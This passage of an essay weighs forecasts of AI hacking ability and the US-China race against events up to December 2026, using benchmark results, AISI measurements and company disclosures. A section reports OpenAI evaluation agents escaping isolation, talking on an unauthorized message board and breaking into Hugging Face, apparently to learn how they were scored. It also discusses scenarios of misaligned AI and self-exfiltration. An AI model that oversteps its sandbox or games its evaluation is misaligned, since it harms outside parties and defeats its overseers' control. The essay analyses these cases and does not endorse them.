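Believing that a short lead would be decisive could be dangerous whether or not it is true. If Chinese leaders thought a few months' lead would let America shut down their armed forces, they would have a strong reason to steal American AI or attack its data centers first. American leaders who believed the same would hurry and keep more secrets, which would confirm China's fears. Aschenbrenner sees part of this problem. In the chapter on the free world, he writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", at least at first, and he considers an early safety treaty fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

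Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies build a lead of about two years, use some of that time to make AI safe, and offer China a deal once it is clear that they will win. China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits. But the offer would come only after the period in which China had the most reason to attack. Buterin objects that the urge to beat China increases the danger, because nobody could counter a single dominant AI power if its AI turned out to be misaligned. These problems don't show that Aschenbrenner is wrong about hacking, but they do mean that governments should want stronger evidence than he gives before they plan around his claim.

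### The lead, the patches and the defenders' AI

The size of the lead matters because attackers and defenders can use the same tools to find bugs. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, summarize a result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that more investment by both sides helps the attacker when both are investing little and helps the defender when both are investing a lot. As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 of them. At 50% it can use 25, and at 99% only about one.

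If AI improves equally on both sides, security may get worse before it gets better. An attacker with better AI than the defender can do far more damage. If the defender finds and fixes 50 of 100 flaws and the attacker finds 90% of the rest, the attacker has 45 to use. Better AI can give defenders the advantage instead, so a company with the best model could let software makers test their products with it before anyone else gets access. Lohn similarly suggests that defenders run attack tools on their own products before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that tools for finding vulnerabilities may also help attackers, and it leaves open how to tilt the balance toward defense. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, also takes no firm position on which side AI will help more. This uncertainty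 is a reason to doubt any forecast of a permanent advantage for attackers.

The example also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. Lohn writes that installing a patch often takes much longer than developing it, because updates can interrupt services or break other software. AI may therefore help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Many firms have got away with weak security because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Cheap AI hackers would remove that protection, and Murphy and Stone expect many more attacks as a result. Defenses that are technically possible often arrive late. In the LessWrong discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people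 out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

Slow patching makes widespread harm likely, but the organizations that patch slowest aren't necessarily the ones that would decide a contest between states. A nuclear command or a leading AI company has far more reason to fix its systems quickly than an ordinary business does. Power and water systems also matter a great deal, but Lohn notes that they are too varied and numerous to defend well.

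Lohn expects defenders to be able to run more capable AI than an intruder can, because they can give it as much computing power as they like on their own machines. This advantage may last, and it helps a great deal against a foreign state. But if the defensive AI is misaligned, as Agent-4 is in *AI 2027*, the advantage belongs to the system its owners most need protection from. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion. At least one of them would still need an AI that people could trust, and he expects the extra work of making one to set a company back by more than three months.

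## The forecasts compared with events up to December 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered *AI 2027* much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. By early December 2026, AI as a whole had progressed more slowly than in that scenario, but AI's hacking ability had improved at least as fast as Dean forecast. The largest strategic effects had not appeared, though *AI 2027* mostly dates those to 2027.

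### The overall pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. They scored 15 numerical predictions, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Because seven of the 15 were about computing power and would have dominated a plain average, they averaged by category, which gave 58 to 66%. The plain average was 75% and the median 84%, so the result depends a good deal on the method. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%, citing new data and a preliminary analysis that they did not describe.

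*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI research sped up less than predicted. In a comment on the grading, the AI Futures Project, which publishes *AI 2027*, explains that its estimate of the speedup for late 2025 was about what it had originally believed for early 2025. It had set the starting value too high, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

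In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. At 75% of the predicted speed, without that adjustment, it would run from roughly August 2027 to late 2028.

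### Cybench and the measured horizons

Dean forecast a score of 80% on Cybench, the set of 40 competition tasks, for December 2025. The best reported score was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Most forecasters guessed too low. The median forecast in a survey with 421 participants was 62%, although half of them expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. Some who guessed too low hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

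Dean expected a perfect score in December 2026, but Anthropic reported one in April for Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task it faced at the first attempt. *Section 3*, an online summary of the hacking tests, notes that Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of technical constraints. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, may have achieved a perfect score in February. The summary says it also did so on first attempts, whereas AI World reports that it needed up to 30 tries, more than the ten Dean allowed. His date was eight to ten months late, or more if a company had such a model before announcing it.

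The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measures hacking horizons directly. It defines them differently from Dean:

| | Dean | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Human comparison | a top team of five | one expert |
| Limit on the AI | the cost of paying people for the task | 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) |
| Tasks | hacking in general, inferred from competitions | AISI's own self-contained exercises |
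| Longest task | 25 hours | 12 hours |

The rate of growth is easier to compare than the level. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Dean's figures for 2025 and 2026 imply a doubling about every five months, which is very close. AISI itself had estimated eight months in November 2025. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above the 4.7-month trend. AISI had six tasks longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

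Whether the level was also ahead of Dean's forecast depends on how much easier test tasks are than real hacking. His curve gives about an hour and a half for a team of five in April 2026, or 7.5 person-hours. Models that reliably do 8 to 12 hours of expert work appear to be ahead of that. But Dean divided competition times by five because real targets are messier, and the same adjustment reduces AISI's 12 hours to 2.4, which is behind his curve. The models' true limit could be far higher, because AISI had no tasks long enough to find it.

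AISI also has two simulated company networks, which are closer to a whole campaign. The first, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the other network in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" 3 times. These results are good evidence that AI can do more than short, separate hacking jobs. However, the attacker started with access to the network and nobody was defending it, so the tests don't show whether an AI could stay hidden for weeks.

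In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model at this level as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Either ability would come close to superhuman hacking. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had either one, but because it might, the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

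AI's hacking ability also improved on Dean's schedule in 2025, while the speedup of AI research fell behind. His forecast from 2027 onward assumes that the two rise together. One year of uncertain estimates can't refute that assumption, but it suggests that AI hackers could keep improving quickly without an intelligence explosion.

### Whether hacking came first

Mythos Preview is the best real counterpart to Agent-2, the AI that OpenBrain keeps in-house in January 2027 because of its hacking abilities. AI World credits Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious flaws in software in use, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model through a defensive program instead of releasing it publicly. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on a developers' forum, identifies the program as Project Glasswing.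 According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the reasoning was that attackers with the next generation of models might target the software behind banks, hospitals and power supplies, so defenders should find the flaws first.

This happened about nine months earlier than in *AI 2027*, and much more openly. In that scenario, OpenBrain tells only a small group what Agent-2 can do, whereas Anthropic announced its model's abilities and used them to fix security flaws, much as Lohn had recommended.

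*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an independent review of 53 of the scenario's predictions, also counts Mythos Preview as early. In April it rated 27 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, but it found most of the predictions about AI's abilities behind schedule. Its author concludes that risks are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. But hacking is itself an ability, so it is simpler to say that hacking ran ahead of the other abilities in the scenario.

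AI did not improve faster at hacking than at everything else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) shows the model ahead of its best competitor on 17 of 18, with a median lead of 13 points on those 17. AI also improved very fast at mathematics. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, from 2% to 24%, and by the end of 2025 the best score was 41%. Mythos Preview was a better model in general, but its improvement at hacking worried people most.

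The gap between AI's abilities in hacking and biology is smaller than Scott Alexander's prediction would suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by the end of 2025, AI could do half of apprentice-level hacking tasks unaided. But according to a summary by the news site DIGIT, the report also found that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them.

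OpenAI raised its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "High" in 2025, before hacking reached that level. In December of that year, the company was still only warning that upcoming models would probably reach "High" for hacking, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI defines the levels separately for each field, so the two ratings needn't mean equal danger. AI may well have become a useful adviser on biological weapons before it became a first-rate hacker, but anyone it advised would still need a laboratory, which was one of Alexander's points.

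The most recent case involves both hacking and mathematics. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they had existed all along. They don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods.

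Two days earlier, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both accounts can be true, because a weakness may make a code easier to attack but still impractical to break. Still, only a few human specialists can find new weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so the discovery strengthens the case that AI is overtaking the best attackers. It gives no reason to think that AI's hacking skills are ahead of its mathematical skills.

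### Governments, theft and the size of the lead

The US government reacted quickly to the cryptographic discoveries. On December 2, three agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. A mathematical weakness can affect every system that uses the same algorithm, so it is much more useful for a broad attack than a bug in one product. In this case, defenders learned of the weakness early and already had a replacement, but they still have to install it.

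Governments have not taken the more drastic steps that Aschenbrenner expected. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's scorecard, finds substantial support up to May 2026 for his forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but little for his political ones. The leading companies had not merged into a national project, and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars. The United States had loosened its limits on chip exports, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. That decision suggests that American leaders did not believe a short lead in AI would decide everything. But some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, and the scorecard ends only six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

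By early December 2026, no theft of a leading American company's newest model weights had become public, nor had any AI-run attack that disabled a country's armed forces or essential services. This is little evidence for or against *AI 2027*, because China doesn't steal Agent-2 in that scenario until February 2027, and because a successful thief would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

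China may also have less need to steal models. Alexander had expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to trail the best closed ones by one to two years. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap at six to seven months. *Situational Awareness* had predicted that open models would fade, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* calls this the essay's clearest miss.

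If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of six to seven months makes the leader's horizon 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's. Dean forecast that OpenBrain would have a 2.5-fold advantage over DeepCent in December 2026, which is close to the real gap. Participants in his online session thought serious sabotage would take a much larger gap than this, with a horizon about 23 times as long as the rival's. The comparison is rough because AISI's trend excludes the jump in April 2026 and companies may have much better unreleased models.

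The short lag is worse for ordinary defenders. If it held, downloadable models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have appeared around October or November 2026, leaving those with access to Project Glasswing about half a year to make repairs. Anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model, and using it can cost very little. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* also predicts that the strongest hacking abilities will soon spread beyond a few American companies.

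The top American companies are also closer together than in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among these companies at zero to two months. That is within the three months Kokotajlo had hoped for, though he was referring to the lead during the intelligence explosion.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was the most alarming known case of AI hacking that year, and no hostile state was involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.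 They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

In *AI 2027*, the safety team worries that an AI might break out to survive, but the misaligned Agent-4 is too careful to try. The real agents had a much more trivial aim and were far less cautious, which is reassuring about their long-term plans but not about the barriers around them. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also seen its models' activity go beyond the intended limits, which it attributed to the test setups combined with the models' growing abilities. These incidents show that AI agents will sometimes use their hacking skills on outsiders without being told to, and that large numbers of them can join in. They don't show that an AI could copy itself out of a well-guarded company and survive, which Dean gave less than a 1% chance of success in December 2026.

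### How the forecasters and their critics read the record

Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, written two weeks after the announcement, calls the model "a real but incremental step". It notes that language models are well suited to finding flaws in source code, and that slightly older models might have found the same flaws Mythos did. It predicts that defenders will eventually come out ahead, at least for phones, browsers and large internet services, which companies can patch quickly. Cars, electrical transformers and industrial equipment are much harder to update, so there may be a few years of constant hacks first. AISI's tests make it hard to call the pace of progress incremental, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. The tests don't contradict the prediction about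 defenders, because AISI has not yet tested these models against an active defender.

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts earlier again during 2026. In February his median for fully automated coding was 2029, and by spring it was mid-2028. In November he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He said this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who is more skeptical of an intelligence explosion. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil doubts that AI could keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed supply of chips and data.

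Their disagreement matters a great deal for the later rows of Dean's forecast, where the horizon grows 40,000-fold in a year, but it has little bearing on what AI hackers can already do. If Erdil is right, AI hacking may keep improving at roughly its measured rate, with the horizon doubling every 4.7 months. The horizon would then grow about sixfold during 2027, which would still be a large change for network defenders.

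Both men also think the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will need a treaty to manage superintelligence. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had already worked out such a treaty in *AI 2040*, a second scenario published in July 2026 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up, and accept that each side could destroy the other's AI computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, all AI chips would go to secure data centers that both countries can inspect.

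Hackers would have less to gain in that world than in *AI 2027*. Spies would gain nothing by stealing research that everyone can read, and a country that secretly sabotaged its rival would risk losing its own chips. Data center security would matter more, because the treaty depends on each side trusting what it sees there. These differences come from the treaty, so they don't mean the group now expects AI hackers to be weaker or less important if the race continues.
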